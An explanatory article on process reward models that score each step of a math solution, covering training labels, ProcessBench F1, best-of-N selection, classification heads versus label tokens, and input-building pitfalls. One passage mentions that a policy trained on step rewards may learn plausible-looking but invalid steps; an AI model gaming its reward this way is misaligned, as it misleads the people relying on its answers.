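# Step-classifier process reward models: how they are trained and tested

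## What a step classifier is and how it is scored

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution. PRMs are usually used in mathematics, where one language model, the policy, writes a solution line by line and the PRM grades each line. A step classifier is the simplest kind of PRM. Developers build one by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, the backbone, to output a probability of "correct" at the end of each step. It reads the solution once and writes no comments. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes most existing PRMs as models that classify each step independently.

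### One flawed solution and its five scores

A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, uses this problem to illustrate the screen on which people labelled steps. The five-step solution below and its scores are invented.

| Step | Text | Correct? | Step score |
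|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x. | yes | 0.95 |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | yes | 0.93 |
| 3 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | yes | 0.90 |
| 4 | So 5x = 6x − 7. | no, 2(3x − 7) is 6x − 14 | 0.30 |
| 5 | So x = 7. | follows from step 4, but the value is wrong | 0.40 |

The classifier's input is a single string containing the problem and then all five steps, with a boundary marker such as a line break or a special separator token after each step. The classifier outputs one score at each boundary. Language models of this type process text from left to right, so the score at the end of step 3 depends only on the problem and steps 1 to 3. One pass over the text therefore yields all five scores, which come either from a small extra output layer or from the probability of a chosen token such as "+".

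*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) writes the model as $r_\theta(c_t \mid x, y_{1:t})$, where $x$ is the problem, $y_{1:t}$ are steps 1 through $t$, $\theta$ is the set of trainable weights, and $c_t$ is 1 if step $t$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. The step score is the probability that $c_t = 1$.

Step 4 is the first error, so its low score of 0.30 is appropriate. Reasonable people could label step 5 either way, because its algebra is valid given step 4 but its value for x is false. The common test for step classifiers avoids this problem by scoring only the predicted position of the first error.

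### Outcome reward models and critic models

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution and is trained on whether the final answer is right. The solution above ends in 7, so its outcome label is 0, but that label doesn't identify step 4 as the error.

The difference is mainly in the labels. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to predict the same target at every token of a solution, then used only the prediction at the last token. Such an ORM could also give a score after each step. But in training, the three correct steps in the example would be labeled 0, just like the wrong one, so the model would have to learn where errors tend to occur from many such solutions.

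Outcome labels are easy to produce, because a program can compare the final answer with a reference, but they don't show when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. This is much more common on harder problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check model-written solutions with correct final answers. The experts found an error in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 51.8% of those to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

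A critic model is a language model that writes an analysis of a solution before it judges the steps. In the example, it might expand 2(3x − 7) to get 6x − 14, compare that with the 6x − 7 in the text, and then name step 4 as wrong. This takes many generated tokens per solution, while a step classifier generates none. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls step classifiers "discriminative" and PRMs that first write a critique "generative". Many generative PRMs still end with the same type of number as a step classifier, the probability of "yes" against "no" as the next token. They differ from step classifiers in writing out their reasoning first.

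### What people do with the scores

The oldest use is picking among finished solutions. This requires one score per solution, so the step scores must be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiply them and interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. The example solution gets 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.40, or about 0.10. Another solution with the same first three scores, but with correct fourth and fifth steps scored 0.92 and 0.94, would get about 0.69 and be chosen instead. Another common rule takes the lowest step score, which is 0.30 in the example. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' tests, where four scoring variants got between 77.4% and 78.2%. Multiplying does slightly penalize long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, even though no single step looks doubtful.

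Scores can also guide a solution while it is being written. A search procedure generates several candidates for the next step, scores them, and drops the low-scoring ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this use alongside scoring finished solutions. In the example, the score of 0.30 would send the procedure back to retry step 3 before it wrote step 5.

The last use of a PRM is as a reward while the policy is being trained. It gives the policy a signal at every step, whereas an outcome reward gives only one, at the end of a long text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple form of this step reward, the logarithm of the step score. In the example, the rewards for steps 1 to 3 would be close to zero (−0.05, −0.07 and −0.11) and step 4 would get −1.20, so the penalty would fall mostly on the step where the mistake begins.

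Some evidence suggests that this helps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with step rewards and raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%. The same training with an ORM reached 81.8%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step rewards and to 31.3% with the ORM. However, the policy optimises whatever the classifier rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if plausible-looking steps score as well as valid ones, the policy may come to sound right while becoming less reliable.

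### Where labels come from and what they mean

A step classifier learns from solutions whose steps already carry labels. Researchers get these from people, from rollouts or from other language models.

The most direct way to get step labels is to have people write them. OpenAI released one such dataset, PRM800K, with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and "neutral" covered steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful.

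Rollouts replace human labelers with sampling. A rollout is one completion of a partial solution. For example, a policy is given the first three steps of a solution and finishes it, and the final answer is then checked. Wang and colleagues drew eight rollouts from each step. The results can give a hard label, which is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the known answer and 0 otherwise, or a soft label, which is the fraction of rollouts that reach it. Both are called Monte Carlo labels, after the family of methods that estimate a quantity by random sampling.

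An LLM judge is a language model prompted to check the steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, to label 860,000 solutions this way. All three sources of labels produce errors, and rollouts and judges produce different ones.

The labels also differ in what they measure. A human labeller or an LLM judge marks whether a step is correct, while rollouts measure how likely a particular policy is to succeed from there. Suppose a weak policy continues from step 3 of the example eight times and gets the multiplication wrong in three of those attempts. The soft label is then 5/8, or 0.625, even though the step is correct. A stronger policy might succeed all eight times and give the same step a label of 1. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM, which should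 evaluate the current step, from a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome. In their view, training a PRM on Monte Carlo labels turns it into something like a value model.

Both meanings are still in use. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* defines the label as step correctness, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the step reward as the probability that the partial solution leads to a correct final answer. Readers need to know which of these a step score of 0.6 estimates.

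What a score means also affects how the scores should be combined. If each score is the chance that one step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. If each is the chance of eventual success, the last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying counts the same uncertainty several times. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that for classifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels, choosing solutions by the last score alone gave better results than using the product or the minimum. For classifiers trained on labels from people or an LLM judge, the product and the minimum did better than the last score.

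### Best-of-N

In a Best-of-N test, a policy writes N solutions to each problem, the classifier picks the solution with the highest overall score, and a program grades that solution by its final answer. The result is the percentage of problems answered correctly.

A best-of-N score is best read alongside two other numbers. The first is the accuracy of majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer among the N solutions. It needs no classifier, so it is the baseline to beat. The second is pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right. This is the ceiling, since no method of picking can find a correct answer that isn't there. The gap between the two can be narrow. Zhang and colleagues measured 66.2% for majority voting and 74.7% for pass@N, using eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and averaging over seven benchmarks. Their own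 7-billion-parameter classifier scored 67.6%, a gain of 1.4 points over majority voting out of a possible 8.5.

### ProcessBench and its F1 score

ProcessBench tests how well a classifier judges individual steps, which best-of-N does not. It has 3,400 solutions, 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, all generated by twelve open models. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics to mark the earliest error in each solution, or to mark that it had none. They kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed, which excluded about 30% of the initial solutions.

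The model under test has the same task as the annotators. A step classifier gives each step a score, so the tester sets a cut-off and takes the first step that scores below it as the prediction. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.5. For PRMs that output unthresholded scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that did best on the GSM8K portion. At 0.5, the prediction in the running example is step 4, which counts as a success. If step 3 had scored 0.45, the prediction would have been step 3 and the case would have counted as a failure, even though the classifier would have been right to reject the solution.

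This gives two accuracies. Let $a$ be the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first error, and $b$ the percentage of sound solutions that it passes as sound. ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The score uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A model that accepted every solution as correct would have $a = 0$ and $b = 100$, which gives an ordinary average of 50 but an F1 of 0. A model that flagged an error in every solution would also have an F1 of 0.

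A real case comes close to this extreme. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the Monte Carlo labels of the Math-Shepherd dataset and tested it on Omni-MATH. It found the first error in 4.0% of the flawed solutions and passed 95.0% of the sound ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 4.0 \times 95.0}{4.0 + 95.0} = \frac{760}{99} \approx 7.7$$

The classifier located only about 30 of 759 errors, yet the ordinary average of its two accuracies would have been 49.5, which would make it look merely mediocre. The same backbone fine-tuned on PRM800K found the first error in 29.8% of flawed solutions, more than seven times as often. Its accuracy on sound solutions was somewhat lower, at 86.1%, and its F1 was 44.3.

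Critic models scored well above PRMs in the first ProcessBench results. The best PRM that Zheng and colleagues tested in December 2024 averaged 56.5 over the four subsets, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, prompted as a critic, averaged 87.9. A month later, Zhang and colleagues' step classifiers scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, above GPT-4o's 61.9 but below o1-mini. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a general judge model that works more like a classifier, giving a probability in reply to "is step k correct?", and reports better step-level results on ProcessBench than a dedicated PRM achieved.

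### Process against outcome supervision, 2022 and 2023

The case for labelling steps was weak at first. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using GSM8K. A 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on worked solutions wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a reward model then weighted the votes for each answer. They trained an ORM on final answers. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct, and the mistake and all later steps were labelled incorrect.

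The two had similar error rates. The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, against 22.3% for plain majority voting. The team also measured trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contained a wrong step. It was 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, but these figures are noisy. When both raters had to see an error, trace error was 0.6% with the ORM and 0.5% with the PRM. When one rater was enough, it was 8.3% and 6.5%. The comparison also wasn't between independently trained models, because the team started the PRM from the trained ORM's weights to make up for the small number of human labels.

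The ORM may have done so well because it learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it learned this without any step labels because recognising a correct step is easier for a model than computing the answer internally and checking it. They caution that this might not hold outside their dataset.

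Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI got a different result in May 2023. They fine-tuned their reward models from GPT-4, trained the PRM on PRM800K, and tested on 500 held-out MATH problems, with up to 1,860 solutions for each. The PRM ranked solutions by the product of their step scores and picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. It beat both the ORM and majority voting at every number of solutions per problem, and its lead grew as that number rose. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

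This is a flawed comparison of the two kinds of supervision, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, because the training sets also differed. The team deliberately filled PRM800K with wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly, while the ORM learned from an ordinary random sample that was about ten times as large and had no overlap with PRM800K.

So they ran a second experiment on identical data. They took small models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute, and sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. The large PRM stood in for the human labellers, and each solution got labels of three kinds:

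- process labels, meaning the large PRM's verdict on every step up to the first one it marked wrong (it marked a step wrong if it gave "negative" a probability above 20%);
- outcome labels from the large PRM, which called a solution correct only if it accepted every step;
- outcome labels from a check of the final answer.

The flawed solution about the fraction would get the labels 1, 1, 1, 0 under process labelling and a single 0 under either form of outcome labelling. If a second mistake had happened to produce the correct answer, 14, the answer check would have returned 1, but the large PRM would still have returned 0 if it caught the error.

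When the reward models picked among 500 solutions, those trained on process labels did best at every dataset size, followed by those trained on the large PRM's outcome labels and then those trained on the answer check. The large PRM's outcome labels did better than the answer check because they no longer rewarded solutions that reached the right answer by luck. That can't explain the further gain from process labels, because both sets of labels came from the same verdicts. The remaining difference is that process labels show where the error is. This is the best evidence in the two papers that step labels add information of their own, although a model rather than a human judged the steps. The final grading used the true answers.

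Lightman and colleagues list three differences that might explain why Uesato and colleagues found almost no gap between process and outcome supervision on GSM8K. The later study used a more capable model, harder problems and far more process labels. Lightman and colleagues set the first aside, since their small models also benefited from process supervision, and point mainly to the amount of supervision. In their scaling curves, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made, and process supervision does better as its quantity grows.

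Wang and colleagues offer a different reason, that GSM8K solutions are short and an ORM can easily find the fault in them. They trained both kinds of model on the same sampled solutions. When the models picked among 256 solutions from LLaMA2-70B, the PRM's lead over the ORM was 1.4 points on GSM8K (93.2% against 91.8%) and 4.1 points on MATH (44.5% against 40.4%). The larger lead on MATH doesn't clearly support their explanation, because GSM8K had much less room for improvement. The PRM removed a larger share of the ORM's remaining errors on GSM8K (about 17%) than on MATH (about 7%). It probably also matters that only 3.5% of correct answers on GSM8K hide a faulty step, so an outcome label is nearly as good as a label for the whole reasoning. Neither study varied the dataset and the amount of supervision separately, so the explanations remain compatible.

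The PRM's advantage also seems to depend on having step labels in the field being tested. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained a PRM with step labels for mathematics and only whole-solution labels for everything else. When choosing among 64 solutions, the PRM beat the ORM on MATH problems at every model size. The results were mixed on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The 9-billion-parameter PRM was ahead of the ORM on code but behind on science, while the 32-billion-parameter PRM was ahead on science but behind on code.

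## Output layer: a classification head or label tokens

A pretrained language model outputs a score for every possible next token, so developers of step classifiers have to adapt it to judge a step. Some add a classification head, a small new layer that maps the model's internal state to a class. Others keep the model's own output layer and train it to predict a label token, such as "+" for a correct step and "−" for a wrong one. In the simplest case, the two designs compute the same function.

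### From the hidden state to a step score

At each token, the backbone produces a hidden state $h$, a list of numbers that depends on all the text up to that point. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the list typically has about 4,000 entries. Both designs convert the hidden state at the end of a step into one probability.

The smallest classification head has one weight for each entry of $h$, plus a single extra number, the bias $b$. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds everything up, and passes the total through the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

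$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Many heads have two outputs instead, one logit for "correct" and one for "wrong". A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Hugging Face's TRL training library includes a tool that uses a two-output head, documented on the manual page *PRM Trainer*.

The label-token design adds no layer because it uses the language model's existing vocabulary layer, a table of weights with one row per token and often more than 100,000 rows. The logit of a token is the dot product of its row and $h$, and a softmax over all the logits gives the probability of each possible next token. The developer picks a single token for each label and trains the model to give the right one a high probability immediately after the last token of each step. Lightman and colleagues built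 their PRM this way, so a standard language-model training pipeline could handle it without changes.

### Two label tokens amount to a linear head

Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be the rows of the vocabulary layer for "+" and "−". If the softmax covers only these two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, the step score is

$$s = \frac{e^{w_+ \cdot h}}{e^{w_+ \cdot h} + e^{w_- \cdot h}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{w_+ \cdot h}$ gives

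$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_+ - w_-)\cdot h}} = \sigma\big((w_+ - w_-)\cdot h\big)$$

Comparing the logits of two label tokens is equivalent to using a linear head whose weight vector is the difference between the tokens' rows in the vocabulary layer. This head usually has no bias, because the vocabulary layers of most current models don't have one.

For example, if the hidden state is $h = (2, 1)$ and the label-token weights are $w_+ = (0.9, 0.3)$ and $w_- = (0.1, 0.1)$, the logit for "+" is 2.1 and the logit for "−" is 0.3. Their exponentials are 8.17 and 1.35, so the score is $8.17/(8.17 + 1.35)$, or 0.86. The equivalent head has weights $(0.8, 0.2)$ and outputs $\sigma(1.8)$, which is also 0.86.

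The same algebra applies to a head with two outputs. Only the difference between its rows affects the score, so one output with a sigmoid can produce the same scores as two outputs with a softmax, and the choice between them is a coding convention.

Zhang and colleagues gave their classifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a head with two linear layers. With nothing between them, two linear layers are equivalent to one, because a linear function of a linear function is linear. The usual reason to have two is to put a nonlinear function between them, which lets the head compute scores that no pair of token rows could produce from the same hidden state. It's unclear how much this matters when the whole backbone is also being trained, since the backbone already has many nonlinear layers.

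### What still differs

**Starting weights.** A new head usually starts with small random weights, so before training it gives every step a score near 0.5, and it first pushes the hidden states in a random direction. Label tokens start from rows of the output matrix learned in pretraining. If "+" and "−" marked right and wrong in the pretraining data, the difference between their rows may already carry some information about correctness. Reserved tokens that never appeared in pretraining largely lack this advantage.

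The label-token design has a different problem at the start of training. After "The denominator is 3x − 7." a pretrained model predicts more algebra, so it may give both label tokens a very small probability. It first has to learn to predict a label in this position. Lightman and colleagues describe the move from language modelling to classification as a large shift, and found that they needed low learning rates to keep training stable.

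A classification head and a pair of label tokens learn at different speeds even when they start with the same scores. If the softmax covers only the two label tokens, each update moves $w_+$ and $w_-$ by equal amounts in opposite directions. Their difference therefore moves twice as far as the weight vector of a one-output head trained with the same learning rate, and a fair comparison has to account for this.

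**Normalisation.** The softmax can cover two tokens or the whole vocabulary. Suppose the logits are again 2.1 and 0.3, and the exponentials of all the other tokens add up to 2. The full-vocabulary score is

$$\frac{8.17}{8.17 + 1.35 + 2} \approx 0.71$$

A softmax over only "+" and "−" gives the step a score of 0.86. A softmax over the full vocabulary gives it 0.71, because other tokens take 17% of the probability, though the ratio of "+" to "−" is the same. The difference compounds when step scores are multiplied, so five steps like this one give a product of 0.47 with the two-token softmax and 0.18 with the full one.

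Restricting the softmax to the two label tokens can also change whether a step passes. Suppose "+" gets a probability of 0.45, "−" gets 0.35 and all other tokens together get 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.5, the step fails on the full vocabulary, but it passes when only the two labels count, because its score rises to 0.45/0.80, or 0.56. The order of two steps can also reverse if more probability goes to unrelated tokens at one of them. OpenR's *Supervised Training for PRMs*, the manual page of an open-source project on reasoning models, applies the softmax to the logits of "+" and "−" alone.

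The choice affects training too. Let $m$ be the total probability of the two label tokens, 0.83 in the example. The usual training loss for a correct step is the negative logarithm of the probability of "+", and it splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(+) = -\log \frac{p(+)}{m} - \log m$$

The 0.34 is the sum of 0.15, which measures how well the classifier separates correct from wrong, and 0.19, which measures how much probability it still gives to irrelevant tokens. Training on the full vocabulary reduces both terms, so by the end $m$ is usually close to 1 and the two versions of the score nearly agree. The two versions can differ again on unfamiliar input, such as a solution in a format absent from the classifier's training data. Recording $m$ along with the score is an easy way to notice this.

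Label tokens work with existing software. Ordinary fine-tuning code can train them if it lets developers choose which token positions count toward the loss, and any inference server that reports next-token probabilities can return the scores. A classification head often needs special support. For example, to load Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B according to Qwen's instructions, users have to allow custom code from the model's repository to run.

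A classification head computes far fewer outputs than a label-token model that scores its whole vocabulary. For a 1,000-token solution and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the label-token model computes 150 million logits, while a two-output head computes 2,000. The label-token model can avoid most of the extra computation by using only the output-matrix rows for "+" and "−", and only the hidden states at step boundaries.

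Label tokens also cause some problems of their own. Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, have separate tokens for "+" with and without a leading space, and training on one but reading the score of the other gives meaningless results. In some smaller models, the vocabulary layer shares its weights with the input embedding layer, so changing the row for "+" slightly changes how the model processes "3 + 4". Reserved tokens avoid this side effect but give up the possible head start from pretraining.

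### Output layers of published classifiers

Lightman and colleagues kept their labellers' three marks, positive, neutral and negative, as separate outputs, so they could decide after training whether a neutral step counts as correct. A two-class head would have required that decision before training. For example, logits of 1.0 for positive, 0.5 for neutral and 0.2 for negative give probabilities of 0.49, 0.30 and 0.22. If only "positive" counts as correct, the step scores 0.49 and just fails a cut-off of 0.5. If "neutral" counts as well, it scores 0.78. Their best-scoring variant counted neutral steps as correct.

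Three labels also go slightly beyond the simple equivalence. With "neutral" counted as correct, the score is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{pos}} + e^{z_{neu}}}{e^{z_{pos}} + e^{z_{neu}} + e^{z_{neg}}}$$

where each $z$ is a logit. No single linear head reproduces this in general, although a head with three outputs does.

Qwen's example code for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B uses a classification head. The code adds a reserved special token after every step and runs the model once over the whole conversation. It then applies a two-way softmax at every position and returns the probability of the positive class only at the special tokens.

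The example is a word problem about lawn flamingos. Neighbours put out 18 pink ones, take back a third, paint those white, return them and later add 18 more pink ones. The solution's second step correctly calculates that 12 pink flamingos remain but then still counts 18. The four step scores are 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0. The classifier gives the faulty step a low score but gives high scores to the two steps that build on it, including the last, which reaches the wrong answer of 30 instead of 24. Someone who used only the last score would therefore accept this solution, but someone who used the lowest score would reject it.

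The two scores of 1.0 are partly a rounding effect. The code uses bfloat16, a compact number format in which neighbouring values just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so a probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. This creates ties when a test ranks many good solutions. Converting the logits to a more precise format before the softmax reduces these ties, including in label-token classifiers.

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) applies step classifiers outside mathematics, to assistants that answer a question through a chain of calls to tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. It uses the simplest version of the head design, a linear head on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to output the probability that a step is correct.

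In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a label-token classifier to score the reasoning steps of a model that writes test cases for faulty programs. They chose two reward tokens, $r^+$ and $r^-$, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to predict one of them at the end of the text. The step score is the probability of $r^+$, and the yes-or-no verdict is whichever token is more probable. Normalisation doesn't affect the verdict, because both probabilities have the same denominator. The verdict was correct for 77.1% of 450 steps with human-checked labels.

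| Classifier or tool | Output layer | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | label tokens for positive, neutral and negative | after the last token of each step |
| OpenR | label tokens "+" and "−", softmax over these two | a special token at the end of each step |
| Gan and colleagues | two reward tokens | the end of an input that stops after the step |
| Qwen | head with two classes | a reserved special token after each step |
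| Nath and colleagues | linear head with a probability of correctness | the end of a step or of one of its parts |
| Hugging Face | head with two classes | the last token of the separator |

### Building the input

Whichever output layer they choose, developers have to mark the step boundaries and make sure that only those positions count in training. In the running example, the backbone produces a hidden state at every token, perhaps 100 in all, but only the five at the separators have a label. The following pseudocode covers both designs:

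```
ids, read_at = encode(problem), []
for step in steps:
    ids = ids + encode(step) + [SEP]     # SEP is a single, reserved token
    read_at.append(len(ids) - 1)         # position of this separator
assert len(ids) <= max_length            # otherwise the last labels vanish

H = backbone(ids)[read_at]               # five hidden states from one pass

z = H @ w + b                            # design A: classification head
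z = H @ (W[PLUS] - W[MINUS])             # design B: two label tokens

score = sigmoid(z)
loss  = mean(binary_cross_entropy(score, labels))
```

A developer would keep one of the two lines that compute `z`. Everything else is identical, which is the equivalence in practice.

Training libraries usually expect a target for every token, so positions without a label are masked with a filler value that the loss function skips. In PyTorch, this value is −100. In a test for Hugging Face's trainer, the input has 15 tokens and two steps, each ending in a two-token separator. The second tokens of the two separators have targets 1 and 0, and the other 13 tokens have −100.

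Without the mask, the filler positions would need some target, and any choice would change the task. If every token in a step carried the step's label, the model would have to judge "So 5x =" before seeing the right-hand side. In the fraction problem, nothing is wrong with step 4 until the 7 appears at its end. After training with a mask, the outputs at the masked positions have no meaning, but code that reads one by mistake will still return a plausible number between 0 and 1.

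Reusing ordinary language-model training code for label tokens can train the label at the wrong position. That code shifts the targets by one place because the output at each position predicts the *next* token. If a developer sets "+" as the target at the separator's own position, the model learns to predict "+" at the token before the separator. A score read at the separator then comes from an output that was never trained. Token-classification code, which Hugging Face's trainer uses for its head, doesn't shift the targets.

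Hugging Face's trainer separates steps with a line break by default, but many tokenizers have a single token for a full stop followed by a line break. If step 2 of a five-step solution ends in "3x − 7." and a line break follows, a program that searches for the line-break token may miss the end of that step. It would then return only four scores, and every score after the first would be matched to the wrong step.

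The merged token can also cause a less obvious problem. In the test described above, the separator's tokens follow each step's tokens without merging. The scoring script in the manual joins the problem and the steps into one string before tokenizing them, so a full stop and a line break can merge, and the score would then come from a token that never had a label in training. The script also puts a separator between the problem and the first step, while the test input has separators only after steps. The script includes a comment warning users to keep the separator the same as in training, but the tokens must match too, not just the characters.

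A reserved special token avoids most of these problems, because tokenizers treat it as a unit and never join it to its neighbours. Qwen's classifier and OpenR both use one. However, the model has to learn what the new token means. Most of the remaining faults can be caught by checking that the number of scores equals the number of steps, and that the token at each position where a score is read is the one used in training.

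Long solutions can exceed the length limit, which is 1,024 tokens by default in Hugging Face's trainer. Truncating the text from the end removes the last separators and their labels without an error message. This affects long solutions most, so the classifier would learn little about late steps. If an input's only label is at the end, truncation leaves the input with no label.

A score reflects only the text before the position where it is read, so the placement of the step boundary matters. Nath and colleagues tested this on data in which a step consists of a thought, a choice of tool, and the tool's input and output. They trained four versions of the classifier and used each to pick one of 30 attempts per question. When the classifier scored whole steps, 60.3% of its picks had the right answer with the tool's output included and 55.4% without it. When it scored the parts of each step separately,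 the figures were 49.5% and 45.7%. The choice of boundary therefore made a difference of almost 15 points with the same type of head. Some of this difference may be specific to tools, whose output often shows that a call has failed.

### Labels left in the context

A more serious mistake, easy to make with label tokens, is to let the model see the correct labels for earlier steps during training. The easiest way to prepare training text is to write each label after its step and train the model to predict the labels as normal tokens. The running example would become step 1, "+", step 2, "+", step 3, "+", step 4, "−", step 5, "−". A single pass still covers all five predictions, but the model can read the correct label for step 4 when it predicts the label for step 5.

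The harm from leaving earlier labels in the text depends on the labelling rule. Uesato and colleagues marked every step after the first mistake as incorrect. Under that rule, a "−" after step 4 guarantees a "−" after step 5, so the model can copy the earlier label and get a very low loss on later steps without using their content. If the labels stop at the first error, there is never an earlier "−" to copy. The model is then never trained on a step that follows a "−", which matters only if someone later uses it to score one.

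The true labels aren't available when the classifier scores a new solution. The user could insert the classifier's own predicted labels, but this requires a separate pass after each step, and one wrong label affects all the later scores. Inserting "+" everywhere keeps the single pass but marks step 4 as correct when the classifier scores step 5, even if step 4 is wrong. This is harmless in a search for the first error, where a later score only matters if all the earlier steps passed, but it can distort the choice between solutions when that choice depends on the product or minimum of all five scores.

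The clean solution is to keep labels out of the input. The text has the same separator after every step, and the labels appear only in the targets. The backbone predicts "+" or "−" at the separator, but the next input is the following step, not the label. A classification head keeps labels out of the input automatically because its classes aren't tokens.

Gan and colleagues avoid the leak differently, by turning each step into its own training example. Each example contains the problem, the faulty program and the reasoning up to that step, with one label at the end, so no earlier label can appear in it. However, the model has to process the earlier steps again for each new example. For five steps of equal length, it processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 steps' worth of text instead of 5. Their solutions average about three steps, so the extra computation is small, but for a 40-step solution the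 model would process 820 steps' worth instead of 40.

Developers can test whether earlier labels leak into the classifier's input by flipping the stored labels of steps 1 to 4, rebuilding the input and scoring step 5 again. The score stays exactly the same if the input contains no labels, so any change shows that it includes earlier ones.

### Is one design more accurate?

The documentation of the common tools doesn't compare classification heads with label tokens. Hugging Face's manual page describes only the classification head. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, the list of settings for version 0.10.2 of the library that Gan and colleagues used, names trainers for supervised fine-tuning, reward models and preference optimisation.

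We can't tell from the published scores whether a classification head or label tokens work better, because the classifiers also differ in backbone, labels and task. Any of these could explain a gap between two classifiers. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on human labels for mathematics. Nath and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and labels from GPT-4o for tool use. Gan and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter coding model and kept only solutions on which rollouts and an LLM judge agreed about every step.

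A controlled test would train both designs on the same backbone, with the same labelled steps and separators, and tune the learning rate separately for each. It would also repeat each run with several random seeds, because a new head starts from random weights. The algebra gives little reason to expect a large gap between a linear head and two label tokens when there are plenty of labels. A difference is more likely with only a few thousand labelled steps, when the starting weights still affect the result.

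## Which steps to label: up to the first error or all of them

Step 5 of the running example is hard to label because it follows from step 4 but gives the wrong value for x. "Correct" can mean that a step follows from the text before it, or that it is true of the problem. The two meanings usually give the same label up to the first error, but often give different labels after it.

Developers can stop labelling at the first error, mark that error and every later step as wrong, or judge each later step on its own. The last option needs a further rule for valid steps that build on an earlier mistake. Developers can count such a step as correct because it follows from the text before it, or as wrong because it relies on the mistake. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, is close to the second approach. A later step can still be correct if it only restates the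 reasoning so far, but it is wrong if it treats an earlier mistake as fact and draws a conclusion from it.

Here is how the rules would label three invented versions of step 5:

| Fifth step | Stop at first error | All later steps wrong | Judged on validity alone | Wrong if it relies on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So x = 7." | no label | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "So x = −7." (a second slip) | no label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
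| "But 7/14 isn't 2/5. Step 4 should be 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14." | no label | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### What the choice does to the training loss

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to a step's label. The example's first four scores are 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.30, and the labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the losses are 0.051, 0.073, 0.105 and 0.357. Step 5 has a score of 0.40, and its loss depends on the labelling rule:

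| Label of step 5 | Loss on step 5 | Mean loss over labelled steps | Effect on the score of step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.146 | no direct effect |
| wrong | 0.511 | 0.219 | pushes it below 0.40 |
| correct | 0.916 | 0.300 | pushes it above 0.40 |

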